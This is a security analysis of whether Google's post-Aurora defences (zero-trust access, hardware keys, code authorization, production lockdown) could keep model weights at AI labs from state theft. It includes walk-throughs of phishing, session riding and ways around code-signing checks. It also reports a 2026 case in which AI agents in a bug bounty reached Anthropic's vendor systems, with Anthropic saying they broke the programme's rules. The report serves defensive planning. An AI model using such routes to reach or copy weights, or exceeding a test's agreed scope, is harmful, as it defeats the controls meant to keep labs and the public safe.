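# Whether Google's security model after Operation Aurora can protect the weights of frontier AI developers

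## What Google changed after Operation Aurora and what a lab has to protect

Operation Aurora was a hacking campaign against Google and at least twenty other large companies. Google detected it in mid-December 2009 and disclosed it on 12 January 2010. The attackers, whom most accounts place in China, copied some of Google's source code. Google then spent more than a decade rebuilding its internal security. It changed how staff log in, what code may run on the machines behind its services, and how much any one employee can do alone.

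Frontier developers, or labs, are companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. Labs have to guard model weights, which Google did not have to do in 2009. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI are much younger than Google, so it matters whether they can build in a few years the defenses that took Google more than ten, and whether those defenses would keep a thief from getting the weights.

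### The attack

Markoff (2010), in the New York Times article *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System*, gave the fullest early account of the attack, relying on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the investigation. In that account, the attack took less than two days and began when a Google employee in China clicked a link in an instant message. The link led to a malicious web page that gave the intruders access to the employee's computer. From there they reached the computers of a group of developers at Google's headquarters in California, and eventually took control of the repository where the team kept its code. They seemed to know the developers' names in advance, and they had access to Moma, an internal directory that describes what each employee works on. They sent the stolen code to machines at Rackspace, a web-hosting company in Texas, and it could not be traced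 further.

Nicole Perlroth's 2021 book *This Is How They Tell Me the World Ends*, in an extract on Literary Hub, says that several employees in the Beijing office clicked the link, not just one. The linked page, according to Perlroth, exploited a zero-day in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, a flaw that the attackers knew of and Microsoft had not yet fixed, so even a fully updated computer was vulnerable. *Google Hack Attack Was Ultra Sophisticated, New Details Show* (Zetter 2010) reports that researchers at the security firm McAfee said they had never seen such a sophisticated attack on commercial companies outside the defence industry.

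Google noticed the intrusion quickly because it had just installed new tripwires on its network, though these went off constantly. The intern who saw the first signal assumed that another intern had set it off. Over dinner that evening, the security engineers wondered whether an insider was looking for salary records. "We weren't trained to think about spies," Heather Adkins, the director of Google's information security team, told Perlroth. Google called in investigators from Mandiant, and about 250 of its own employees eventually worked on the case.

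The first public account of the attack was Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), a blog post by its chief legal officer, David Drummond. Drummond wrote that the attackers had stolen intellectual property, without specifying what, and said more about another target, the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Google said the attackers got into only two of these accounts and saw subject lines and details such as the creation date, but not the text of any email. Google also found that outsiders were routinely reading the accounts of dozens of other rights advocates, which it attributed to phishing or malware on the users' computers, not to the break-in. In the same post, Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search engine.

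The more serious losses came out later. In April 2010 Markoff's source said the intruders had stolen the code of Gaia, the system through which users and staff signed in to almost all of Google's web services. The intruders do not appear to have taken Gmail users' passwords, but outside experts worried that people who could read the code might find flaws that Google's engineers had missed. They also said the attackers might have meant to plant a back door, a hidden way in for later use, though that would have been very difficult once Google knew of the theft.

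Three years later, The Japan Times (2013) carried a Washington Post report, citing current and former officials, that the attackers had also accessed a database of US surveillance targets. It held years of information, including court orders authorising surveillance of Gmail users. The attackers apparently wanted to learn which Chinese intelligence operatives in the United States were under suspicion. It is unclear how much they learned. Zetter (2013) reported in Wired that the database included classified orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US law on domestic spying for foreign intelligence.

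Alex Stamos, then a partner at the security firm iSEC Partners, said in the trade magazine CIO that the attackers did not need to break into any code-management system, because they had taken over engineers' computers that could already reach the code. He saw a bigger problem in how much the attackers could gather from a few machines, since most engineers had far more access than they needed. Much of what Google did next seems to address this problem.

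Accounts differ on who was responsible. Google said that the attack originated in China. Markoff reported that investigators had traced it to computers at two Chinese campuses but conceded that the attackers might have concealed the true origin. Perlroth blames a group working under contract for the Chinese government, which the US National Security Agency tracked as Legion Yankee. The National Security Archive's *FOIA Release Reveals Fusion Cell Assessment of 2010 WikiLeaks Impact* (2020) names the Elderwood Group and links it to the People's Liberation Army. Organizations that track hacking groups give them their own names, so Legion Yankee and the Elderwood Group may be the same people.

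A leaked US diplomatic cable claimed that China's Politburo had directed the attack, according to a New York Times report noted by Segal at the Council on Foreign Relations. But Hot Air's *Wikileaks shocka* (2010) quotes a Times passage in which the person behind the claim backed away from it. This person said that a senior leader had overseen a campaign against Google's operations in China, but did not know who directed the hacking. It is reasonable to infer that a hacking group working for the Chinese state carried out the attack, but the claim that China's top leaders ordered it is a guess.

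### The rebuild

Google switched on a new layer of encryption for Gmail within hours of announcing the attack, and immediately tightened security at its data centres. Its longer security rebuild had four main parts.

Google stopped treating a connection from inside its network as a reason to trust the user. It now decides whether to allow each request based on who the user is and the state of their device. Google calls this zero-trust design BeyondCorp. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) notes that many other organisations were by then trying to adopt something similar.

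Google gave its staff **hardware security keys**, small devices that use cryptography to prove a login only to the genuine site. An attacker who steals an employee's password through a fake login page can't log in with it alone. The keys would not have stopped the first step of Aurora, in which a web page attacked the browser.

**Production lockdown.** Production means the machines and software that run live services and hold real data, as opposed to staff laptops and office systems. Google moved towards running only reviewed and verified code there and removing people's direct access.

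**Insider controls.** An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, whether by choice or under coercion. Google's main defense is two-party authorization, which requires a second person to approve sensitive actions. This also hinders an outsider who has taken over one employee's account.

The link to Aurora is clearest for zero-trust access, because BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, on a website about the design, dates the start of the project to the attack. Google added the other parts over the following years, and probably not all of them were responses to that one break-in. Google was fairly clearly trying to stop state-backed intruders who get in through an employee's computer, as well as employees who do harm on their own. Adkins, by 2022 a vice president of security engineering, recalled in Security Boulevard's *Hacking Google* (2022) that it had been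 important to present such breaches as serious attacks by nation-states.

### What model weights are

When a lab trains a model, its computers repeatedly adjust an enormous quantity of numbers, called weights, until the model produces good output. The lab then saves the weights in one or more files, which a computer can copy like any other files. Anyone running the model has to load these files onto suitable chips, along with the architecture, a much shorter description of how the weights fit together.

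*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels", the same phrase Markoff used for Gaia, because they are the product of expensive data, computing power and research. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief would avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. These figures are for an earlier generation of models, but weights are worth stealing because training a model costs so much more than running it.

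A lab cannot simply lock its model weights away, because its machines and researchers need to use them. RAND's researchers consider five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the lab's internal use, the public service, and the premises of a customer who runs the model independently. The machines that answer the public need the weights loaded all day, and researchers need them to fine-tune a model, or train it further for some purpose. Routine work multiplies the copies, and some end up in insecure places. Lisa Thiergart said in *Security*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published after RAND's report, that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops.

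Two properties of frontier weights help the defender. First, they are large, in the range of terabytes (thousands of gigabytes), and a thief needs nearly all of them because a small part will not run. Stolen source code is different, since a single page may reveal a valuable secret. Exfiltrating weights (copying them out of an organisation's systems without permission) therefore means moving a lot of data, which is easier to notice or slow down than the removal of a few documents. Second, hardly anyone who uses a model needs to read its weights. Google has to deliver emails to their owners, but a customer of a lab's public service only sends text and gets text back. Most researchers can also work through an interface that doesn't give them the file.

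If the defence fails, however, the lab cannot undo the loss. Nevo and colleagues know of one clear case and one debatable case of a leading model leaking irretrievably. They cite the leaks of a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. No public account ties either leak to a foreign state, so they are evidence about what happens after a leak, but not about how a state would cause one.

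Engineers change source code constantly and can fix the flaws a thief might hope to exploit. After the theft, Google kept using Gaia, under the name Single Sign-On, and strengthened the systems around it. It could also have replaced any stolen passwords. It could not undo the theft of emails and surveillance records, because a spy service can't be made to forget the names it has learned, and stolen weights are just as impossible to take back. Unlike weights, though, an email archive is a collection of separate secrets. Losing part of it harms the people in that part, and the thief still has to read it and work out how to use it.

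Stolen weights keep working after the lab discovers the theft. The lab can change every password, fix the vulnerability and improve the safeguards on its own service, but none of this affects the thief's copy. The copy loses value only as better models arrive, and even then it can still do any harm it could do before. Detecting an intruder within two days would be a respectable result for most kinds of data, but it may be worth very little here if copying the weights takes only one day.

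Besides the weights, a rival would want a lab's research know-how, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes the value of this know-how in terms of computing power: between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Such knowledge sits in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation. Weights are easier to protect because they can be kept in a few guarded places, but a lab that protects them perfectly may still lose its know-how.

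### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. Nevo and colleagues therefore sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them, and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for instance, can likely stop an OC3 operation. For each class, the table gives the size of the operation, an example of who might mount it, and one of the many measures RAND lists for the matching security level.

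| Class and level | Rough upper size of one operation | Example of an attacker | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | Multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) |
| OC2, SL2 | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
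| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | A well-known criminal group, or a disgruntled employee | Approval by more than one person for sensitive access |
| OC4, SL4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, $10 million, and the resources of a state | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
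| OC5, SL5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

The classes describe operations rather than actors, so one state can run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how badly it wants what they have. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. The third class includes both criminal syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled researcher, who has far less money but starts inside the company. RAND groups the two because stopping either takes a comparable investment.

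The higher security levels also offer weaker assurance against the attackers they are meant to stop. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

Nevo and colleagues intend their lists of measures as starting points for security teams to adapt, not as a compliance regime, and they say the levels are not a standard. The level a model needs depends on what it can do and who is likely to want it, so the scale alone can't determine it. The levels rest largely on interviews with 32 experts, who mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder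 an OC5 operation. An SL4 or SL5 label is therefore a summary of divided expert opinion rather than a measurement. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a later document by other authors, borrows RAND's term and sets out an actual standard for the highest level.

Aurora looks like an OC4 operation, though this is an inference from RAND's definitions, not RAND's own grading. The attackers had a zero-day, good intelligence about Google's staff and, in all likelihood, a state behind them. But they targeted dozens of companies in the same campaign, which a state would probably not do if Google were its most important target. If this is right, Google rebuilt its security after an attack from one class below the attackers that the most valuable weights might attract.

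Google does not appear to have published a rating of its own systems on the scale, and the four parts of the rebuild are not enough to infer one, although RAND lists similar measures as general good practice. Hardware keys appear at SL2, multiparty authorization and insider programmes at SL3, and zero-trust access at every level up to SL4, in progressively stricter forms. The levels are cumulative, and the routes to the weights are often independent, so a company could implement all four parts well and still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded machine.

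### What it would mean for Google's model to transfer

People who ask whether Google's security model transfers to the labs can have any of three things in mind.

They may mean copying the design, in which case a lab transfers the security model by putting the same kinds of control in place: zero-trust access, hardware keys, production lockdown and two-party authorization. One can check this, at least roughly, by inspecting the lab's systems.

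They may mean reaching the same level of security. Two companies can have the same controls but differ greatly in how many exceptions they allow, how much old software they leave outside the controls, and whether competent people review the alerts. Google could assign 250 employees to one intrusion, while a young company may have the detection tools but not the staff to respond.

Or they may mean stopping a state from stealing the weights. Matching Google's security would achieve this only if Google's own defences could stop such an attempt, and Google built them to protect other assets, after an attack that was probably not of the highest class. But a lab could also do better than Google, because it has far fewer things to protect and might guard a small number of weight stores more strictly than Google could guard all its email and code.

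A lab might therefore copy the design within a few years, end up with weaker security than Google's, and still not know whether a state could steal its weights. The question is which of Google's controls a lab can reproduce in that time, how close they would come to the strength of Google's own, and whether they would stop an OC4 or OC5 operation from copying a frontier model's weights.

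## Securing staff logins and devices

The Aurora attackers took over an employee's computer in China and worked their way from there to a code repository in California. Ward (2014) explained in *BeyondCorp*, the first of Google's papers on its new design, that most companies are open to this because an attacker who gets through the firewall around the internal network has fairly easy access to the systems inside. Google decided to do without a privileged internal network and moved its internal applications onto the internet.

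Anyone can try to log in to an application on the internet, so Google needed better checks than a password. It built a system that examines the device a request comes from, and hardware security keys that prove who is logging in.

### How Google decides whether to allow a request

When a Google engineer opens an internal bug tracker, the request first reaches an access proxy, a server that sits in front of the application and blocks requests that break the company's rules. Google chose a shared proxy because writing the same checks into every application would have slowed its product launches. The proxy allows or blocks each request based on a yes-or-no decision from a central service called the access control engine.

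Whether Google grants access depends partly on what it knows about the device. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes the inventory that holds this information, which combined more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. Software reports some of the facts, such as the operating system version and the result of the last security scan. IT staff enter others by hand, including the device's owner and the people who may use it. Matching the records is hard because one system may list a laptop under its own serial number and another under the serial number of its hard drive, which a technician may since have moved to a different laptop.

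Google therefore installs a certificate on each device. The certificate is a digital credential that the proxy can check cryptographically, but it does not grant access by itself. A laptop with a new certificate counts as a new device. If a thief copies a certificate to another machine, the inventory shows the same certificate on two machines whose other details differ, and Google's software lowers the level of trust.

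A program called the Trust Inferer uses the inventory to place each device in a trust tier. Google (2019) started with four tiers, from "Untrusted", for devices that should see only public data, to "Highly-Privileged Access". More tiers would have allowed finer rules but confused the staff who had to apply them. To reach a high tier, a laptop might need an encrypted disk, working management software, the latest security patches and records that match across all the sources. A laptop that lacks a minor patch may drop to a middle tier and lose access to some applications. One that lacks a critical patch, or whose antivirus software reports an infection, may reach only the services that repair it. Google can block a stolen laptop completely.

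Each application has a minimum device tier. An engineer can open the bug tracker, for example, only if the laptop meets that tier, the engineer belongs to a group allowed to use the tracker, and the login is valid. Google also asks for proof of the user's presence more often on devices that can reach sensitive data. For the group rules, Google had to redefine its job classifications to establish, for example, who needed source code and who needed customer records, according to eWeek's *Google Outlines Best Practices for Zero-Trust Data Access Controls*.

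A change in a device's status usually reaches the proxies in under a second, but it can take several minutes if it comes from a source that Google has to query at intervals. This delay probably matters much less than the time it takes someone to notice that a laptop is infected, because the inventory lists the laptop as healthy until then.

### How a security key ties a login to the genuine site

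Phishing means tricking people into giving their login details to an impostor, usually on a fake login page. Many companies try to stop it by requiring a one-time code as well as the password. But an attacker can collect the code on the fake page too, and enter it on the real site before it expires.

Google's engineers designed security keys to close this gap. Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, in *Security Keys*, explain that when an employee registers a key with a site, the device generates two linked numbers. The private one stays under the device's control, and the site stores the public one. A login then works as follows:

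1. The site sends the browser a random challenge and a label for the registered pair of numbers.
2. The browser passes the label and a digest of the challenge to the security key, along with the address of the site it is actually connected to.
3. The security key checks that the label belongs to that address, and rejects the request if it does not.
4. If the address is right and the employee touches the key, the device signs the data with the private number.
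5. The site checks the signature with the public number.

The protection comes from the second and third steps. The browser supplies the address, so fooling the employee with a fake page isn't enough. An attacker who forwards a challenge from the real site gets no signature, because the browser reports the fake site's address. Each signature also includes a counter. If the counter goes backwards, someone may have cloned the key.

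By the time of the paper, Google had given keys to more than 50,000 employees. Over the period its engineers examined, 3% of logins with one-time codes failed, while none of those with keys did. Google also estimated that the keys saved thousands of hours of support work a year. CyberScoop reports that keys cut total login time by nearly two-thirds compared with codes sent by text message. Google measured login times among its own staff over two days and mostly compared the keys with small USB devices that typed in a code, so a company that already uses such devices may save less time.

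Krebs on Security reported in July 2018 that Google had seen no successful phishing of its staff's work accounts since it made security keys compulsory in 2017. HotHardware's *Google Leverages Hardware Security Keys To Protect Employees From Phishing Scams* gives the number of staff as 85,000. Most of the company had already switched to keys by late 2015, but Krebs on Security says employees also used codes from a phone app until 2017. The clean record therefore seems to date from when Google stopped accepting the weaker codes, not from when it handed out the keys.

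This is strong evidence, although it comes from Google and has no comparison group. Lang and colleagues concede that the benefit is hard to measure because it consists of attacks that did not succeed. The result is still believable because the keys prevent an employee who falls for a fake page from handing over a usable signature. It applies only to phishing.

### A phishing attack on a lab researcher

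An attacker could send a researcher at a lab a message about a failed training run, with a link to a fake copy of the lab's login page. If the researcher types in a password, the attacker has it. If the lab also uses one-time codes, the fake page asks for one, and the attacker logs in by relaying it to the real site within seconds. If the lab uses security keys instead, the researcher can touch the key without giving the attacker anything they can use to log in.

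The attacker may next try to log in without the key. This could work if the login page will text a code to people who have lost their keys, or if the help desk will reset an account for a caller who sounds convincing.

The attacker still has to pass the device check. Their computer does not belong to the lab and has no certificate, so the proxy puts it in the lowest tier and blocks it from everything internal. Stealing the certificate file may not help, because the attacker's computer would not match the inventory record. At this point the attacker needs the researcher's actual laptop.

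Aurora began by taking over an employee's computer, and neither control does much to prevent that. Suppose the link leads to a page that exploits a zero-day in the browser and installs malware. The laptop is fully patched and its antivirus software detects nothing, so it keeps its high tier. The malware waits until the researcher has logged in with the key, then sends its own requests. The proxy allows these requests because they come from an approved device under the researcher's login.

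Lang and colleagues call this session riding, as distinct from session duplication, in which an attacker copies the means of access and uses it elsewhere at any time. Attackers usually copy a session cookie, a small file that a site leaves in the browser so that the user does not have to log in again for every page. A site that checks only the cookie will accept it from the attacker's computer, even if the researcher logged in with a key. If a proxy also requires the device's certificate, the attacker has to keep working through the infected laptop, where the lab is more likely to notice.

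The lab can make session riding harder by requiring a fresh touch of the security key before sensitive actions. Malware cannot touch the key, but it can wait for the researcher to touch it for some other reason. Security keys of this kind have no screen, so the researcher cannot see what the touch approves.

Even with all these checks in place, an attacker who controls a researcher's laptop can do roughly what the researcher can do. If the researcher's account can read the weights, the attacker can read them too, and the lab has to rely on the controls around the machines that hold them. Trust tiers and narrow groups would have reduced what the Aurora intruders could reach from each engineer's computer.

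### Building it at a young lab

Google had to invent much of this, but a lab can now buy most of the parts. Several manufacturers sell security keys, some for as little as $6 when Lang and colleagues wrote. The industry has adopted their protocol as a standard, and Google has published its code for servers that accept the keys. Google also sells the access proxy as a service. CRN's *Google Cloud Unveils New BeyondCorp Zero Trust Security Platform* describes a product that lets employees and outside workers reach internal web applications without a VPN, the encrypted tunnel companies traditionally used to bring remote staff inside the firewall.

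The lab should start by making an accurate list of what it owns and who needs it, which no vendor can supply. Saltonstall (2018), in *Preparing for a BeyondCorp world*, advises companies to begin with an authoritative list of the computers their employees use, which their management tools may already contain. A lab with one or two thousand laptops can check such a list by hand and keep it accurate by requiring that every new machine be enrolled before anyone uses it.

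The list of applications will probably take longer, because teams sign up for outside software without telling the security staff. The lab will find most of this software in login records and invoices. Google examined its network traffic for the same purpose and found services still running that it had supposedly shut down. The lab then has to decide which groups need each application and what tier of device they must use.

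Issuing keys is quick by comparison. Google issued one for each computer, or about two per employee, and the second key also serves as a backup if the first is lost. Each key carries a certificate that identifies its manufacturing batch, so the lab can reject key models it has not approved.

It should then switch off every other way of logging in. Google's Advanced Protection programme for high-risk users does this. According to Yubico, which makes security keys, text messages and app codes no longer work for people who enrol. Someone will eventually lose both keys, so the help desk needs a recovery procedure that a persuasive caller cannot talk their way past, such as a check in person or approval from the employee's manager over a separate channel. Staff will find these rules annoying, and executives will probably ask for an exemption, although they are among the most likely targets.

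Once the keys are in place, the lab can move its applications behind the proxy one at a time. Google began with rules that copied its old network policy and applied them only to untrusted devices, to test the system without disrupting anyone's work. It simulated stricter rules to see what they would break, and tightened them gradually. Where an application could not comply, Google allowed an exception with a named owner and an expiry date. Without expiry dates, a lab will accumulate exceptions, any of which might give an attacker useful access.

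Mistakes in the inventory can also lock employees out of their applications. Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatched records for a tiny fraction of devices could affect hundreds or even thousands of people. Google keeps a small group of maintainers who can restore an earlier state of the system in an emergency. A lab needs a similar group, and should protect its members' accounts and laptops at least as strictly as those of the researchers who work with weights.

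A young lab has some advantages in adopting Google's system. Google found phones easier to bring into the system than other devices because phones had few old protocols and communicated almost entirely through web traffic. Most of a young lab's tools probably work the same way. Google's migration took many teams many years, but much of that effort went into old systems that a young lab does not have.

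Contractors and outside software are harder to secure. It is safest to give contractors the lab's own laptops and keys. If they use their own machines, the lab can place these in a low tier, as Google does with personal phones, according to SecurityWeek. Outside software runs on the vendor's computers, but the lab can require staff to log in through the lab's own system with a key. Such software often also has standing permission to read the lab's email, calendar or files. When it uses this permission, the request comes from the vendor's server, so the lab can't require an employee to touch a key or inspect the employee's laptop. The lab has to list these connections, limit each one to the data it needs, and be able to turn any of them off quickly.

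### Two cases at Anthropic in 2026

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. The agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models (cited in Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

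Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said they did not reach users' conversations, source code or model weights (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). The company also said that Cathedral had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the vendors' products. If so, the 12-hour figure probably covers only the route that worked.

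Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company's statement to the Washington Post that it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws. According to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it.

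The two companies disagree about what the episode means. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for every company in America and said the defences around the country's most sensitive technology lag seriously behind new methods of attack. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the rules of the programme and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Both have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells security tools and has contracts with federal agencies, and Anthropic has customers and officials to reassure.

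Alex Stamos, who had criticised the excessive access of Google's engineers after Aurora, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Washington Post's request. By 2026 he was chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition. According to 凤凰网, he said the researchers had found a significant problem. He added that every company struggles with the risk from outside applications that connect to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. This seems fair, but nobody has named the vendors or described the flaws, so outsiders cannot tell whether a stricter proxy or narrower permissions would have stopped the agents.

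The other case, in April, concerned Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding software flaws. Outsiders used it anyway, and press accounts of how they did so vary enough to look like several incidents. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator who blamed a group on the chat service Discord. An expert in SiliconANGLE (2026) said access had taken only a contractor, a URL pattern and a guess on the first day. Tom's Hardware traces the access to a breach at Mercor, a company that handles data for AI developers, which in turn followed a breach at the software supplier LiteLLM.

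These accounts probably describe one event. They concern the same model, and the first two appeared within a day of each other. They are also compatible, since members of a Discord group could have combined a contractor's access with details from the Mercor breach to guess the model's web address. No single account confirms the whole sequence, and only Tom's Hardware reports the link to Mercor and LiteLLM. In a separate, earlier lapse, a publicly accessible database revealed that Mythos existed.

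In a statement carried by News Anarchist (2026), an anonymous website, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The group reportedly used the model for harmless purposes such as building simple websites.

If the outsiders did get in by guessing an address, the vendor let people use the system just because they knew where it was. A company that trusts everyone inside its firewall makes the same mistake. A proxy that checked the user and device on each request would have stopped anyone who had only the address, but not someone with a contractor's working login on an approved machine.

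Neither case appears to have exposed model weights. In April the outsiders sent text to the model and got text back. That does not require access to the weights, and Anthropic could end their use by closing the route. A group's use of a vendor's service is poor evidence that a state has the weights, or even access to the model, although the commentator in Fortune inferred that if a Discord group could breach it, China must already have done so.

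The Cathedral case is slightly more reassuring, since breaking into the sales and personnel software did not give direct access to the weights. But nobody has said that the agents tried to reach them, and researchers in a bounty programme are supposed to stop early. An intelligence service would keep going. It could also use salary records and internal messages, like the staff directory that the Aurora attackers could read, to identify who works on the most advanced models and perhaps who might be open to an offer.

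### The cryptography that the keys depend on

Security keys and device certificates both depend on public-key cryptography, in which anyone can check a signature but only the holder of the private number can produce one. The keys that Lang and colleagues describe sign with the ECDSA algorithm on a standard curve, P-256. Google's engineers judged it secure enough at the time and chose it because small devices widely supported it. Someone who broke this algorithm could work out a key's private number from its public one and log in without the device. The lab would then have to switch to keys that use a different algorithm and have every employee register again. A lab buying keys now should ask its supplier when models with post-quantum signatures, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, will be available, and keep a record of every system that accepts the current keys.

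## Locking down the machines that hold the weights

An attacker who has taken over a researcher's laptop can start copying the weights if the researcher's account can open a command line on a machine that stores them. Google has spent years taking this kind of access away from its staff.

### How Google's services identify each other

Google builds its products from small programs, called services, that run on many machines. Its BeyondProd design extends zero trust from people to these services, so each service has to prove its identity cryptographically.

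Borg, the system that assigns programs to machines, gives each service a credential when it starts. In its paper on BeyondProd, Google follows a request for a user's data:

1. The request reaches a server at the edge of Google's network, which passes it to the application's front end.
2. The front end checks the user's login with a central service and receives a ticket, a short-lived credential that identifies the user.
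3. The front end asks a storage service for the data, presenting both the ticket and its own credential.
4. The storage service checks that the front end is genuine and may make such requests, that the ticket is valid, and that this user may see this data. It refuses if any check fails.

A lab could set up its weight store the same way, so that it releases the file only to the program that serves the model. The store would then refuse a request from a thief who had stolen a staff password or broken into an unrelated server.

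The ticket, however, does little to protect weights. An intruder who takes over a mail service's front end can request mail only for users whose tickets the front end holds. A model needs all its weights to answer any customer, so an intruder who takes over the serving program gets all of them.

### Deciding which code may run

A service's identity protects data only if nobody can run their own code under it. Otherwise an engineer could write a ten-line program that copies the weights and run it under the serving program's identity.

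Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* sets out how the company prevents this. At least one other engineer has to approve each change to the source code. A locked-down build system, separate from the people requesting the build, turns the code into a runnable program and signs a certificate that lists what went into it. When someone asks Borg to start the program, Borg issues the credential only if the certificate matches the service's policy. The settings a program starts with go through review too.

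Borg launches more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). Every service on Borg must have a policy, but some policies are lax. A service without sensitive data can turn the check off, and Google occasionally approves exceptions for others. Google names several products that use the strictest settings, including its Spanner database, but does not appear to have published what share of its services use them.

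There are several ways around the check:

- In an emergency, an engineer can override it by giving a written reason. Google's security team receives a notice and a record of the code, but the code runs.
- A reviewer may miss a well-disguised flaw.
- Outside code gets less scrutiny. Google checks that an imported open-source change is appropriate, but often can't review every change its outside developers made.
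- An intruder who exploits a flaw in an approved program is already running inside it and doesn't need to deploy anything.

Google also rechecks running programs at least once a day, which would be too slow if a thief needed only a few hours to copy the weights. A lab should therefore require a second person's approval for any emergency override on a service that can read the weights.

The technology is fairly easy to obtain. Google has published the main ideas as an open specification called SLSA, and Borg inspired Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system that does the same job. At first, Google's binary authorization only reported violations, so its operations staff ended up fixing problems instead of preventing them. Lees and Chuvakin now recommend that new projects start blocking violations almost immediately. A young lab could do this for its serving system, whose code is relatively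 stable.

### Checking a machine as it starts

Reviewed code is not safe on a machine with a tampered operating system, because the operating system can read the memory of every program it runs. Google's defence is Titan, a security chip that Google Cloud introduced in 2017. According to Google's account of its hardware, Titan sits between the memory that stores a machine's startup software and the processor that runs it.

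When the machine starts, Titan computes a digest of the startup software, a short number that changes if anything in the software changes. Each layer of software then computes a digest of the next, up to the operating system. Google encrypts the machine's credential so that Titan will decrypt it only if all the digests match those of the versions Google intended. A machine running anything else can't identify itself to other machines and receives no work.

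This also lets Google force machines to install security fixes. In Google's example, version A of the kernel, the core of the operating system, has a flaw. Google releases version B, issues new credentials that only machines running B can unlock, and revokes the old ones. Any machine still running A drops out of the cluster until it updates.

On a machine that serves a model, these checks would stop an intruder who replaced the operating system to keep reading the weights after a restart. They would probably not catch an intruder who exploited a zero-day in the running kernel, because the digests describe what the machine loaded at startup. Google also worries that attackers could physically tap the connection between the processor and Titan to steal an unlocked credential, and it is still developing a standard defence against this.

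Google builds Titan into its own servers. A lab with its own machines could use a Trusted Platform Module, a standard chip that locks secrets in a similar way, though Google says Titan is better at checking the lowest layers of software. A lab that rents machines depends on its cloud host for much of this protection.

### Keeping people out of production

Google used to administer its machines over SSH, a tool that opens a command line on a remote computer. Someone with SSH access can run almost anything, and it is hard to tell from the logs what they were trying to do. Under Zero Touch Prod, Google now requires every change to its production systems to come from automation, pass a software check, or go through an emergency procedure that leaves a record.

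Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes how an engineer stops a running job. The engineer sends the command to a program called the Tool Proxy, which logs it and checks that the engineer belongs to the right group. Because the command is risky, the proxy waits for a lead to approve it, then runs it and returns the result. The servers refuse administrative commands from anywhere else, except in emergencies. The proxy is an obvious target, so Google has it act only with the permissions of the person who called it.

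Google has also removed most permanent memberships in the groups that control services. According to Google, an engineer who needs access requests membership and gives a reason, a colleague approves it, and the membership usually expires in less than a day. For the services that everything else depends on, such as those that manage identity, no one can act alone even in an emergency, and a security team reviews each use afterwards. The one exception is a set of SSH keys that a single person can use in case Google locks itself out of its own systems. Google keeps these keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware.

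Google has quantified only the reliability benefit. Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) report in *Zero Touch Prod* that Google examined a sample of its written reviews of past outages and extrapolated to the rest. Google estimated that the project could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it considered, and that the savings well exceeded the cost of adoption. This estimate covers accidents, and Google has given no comparable figure for thefts.

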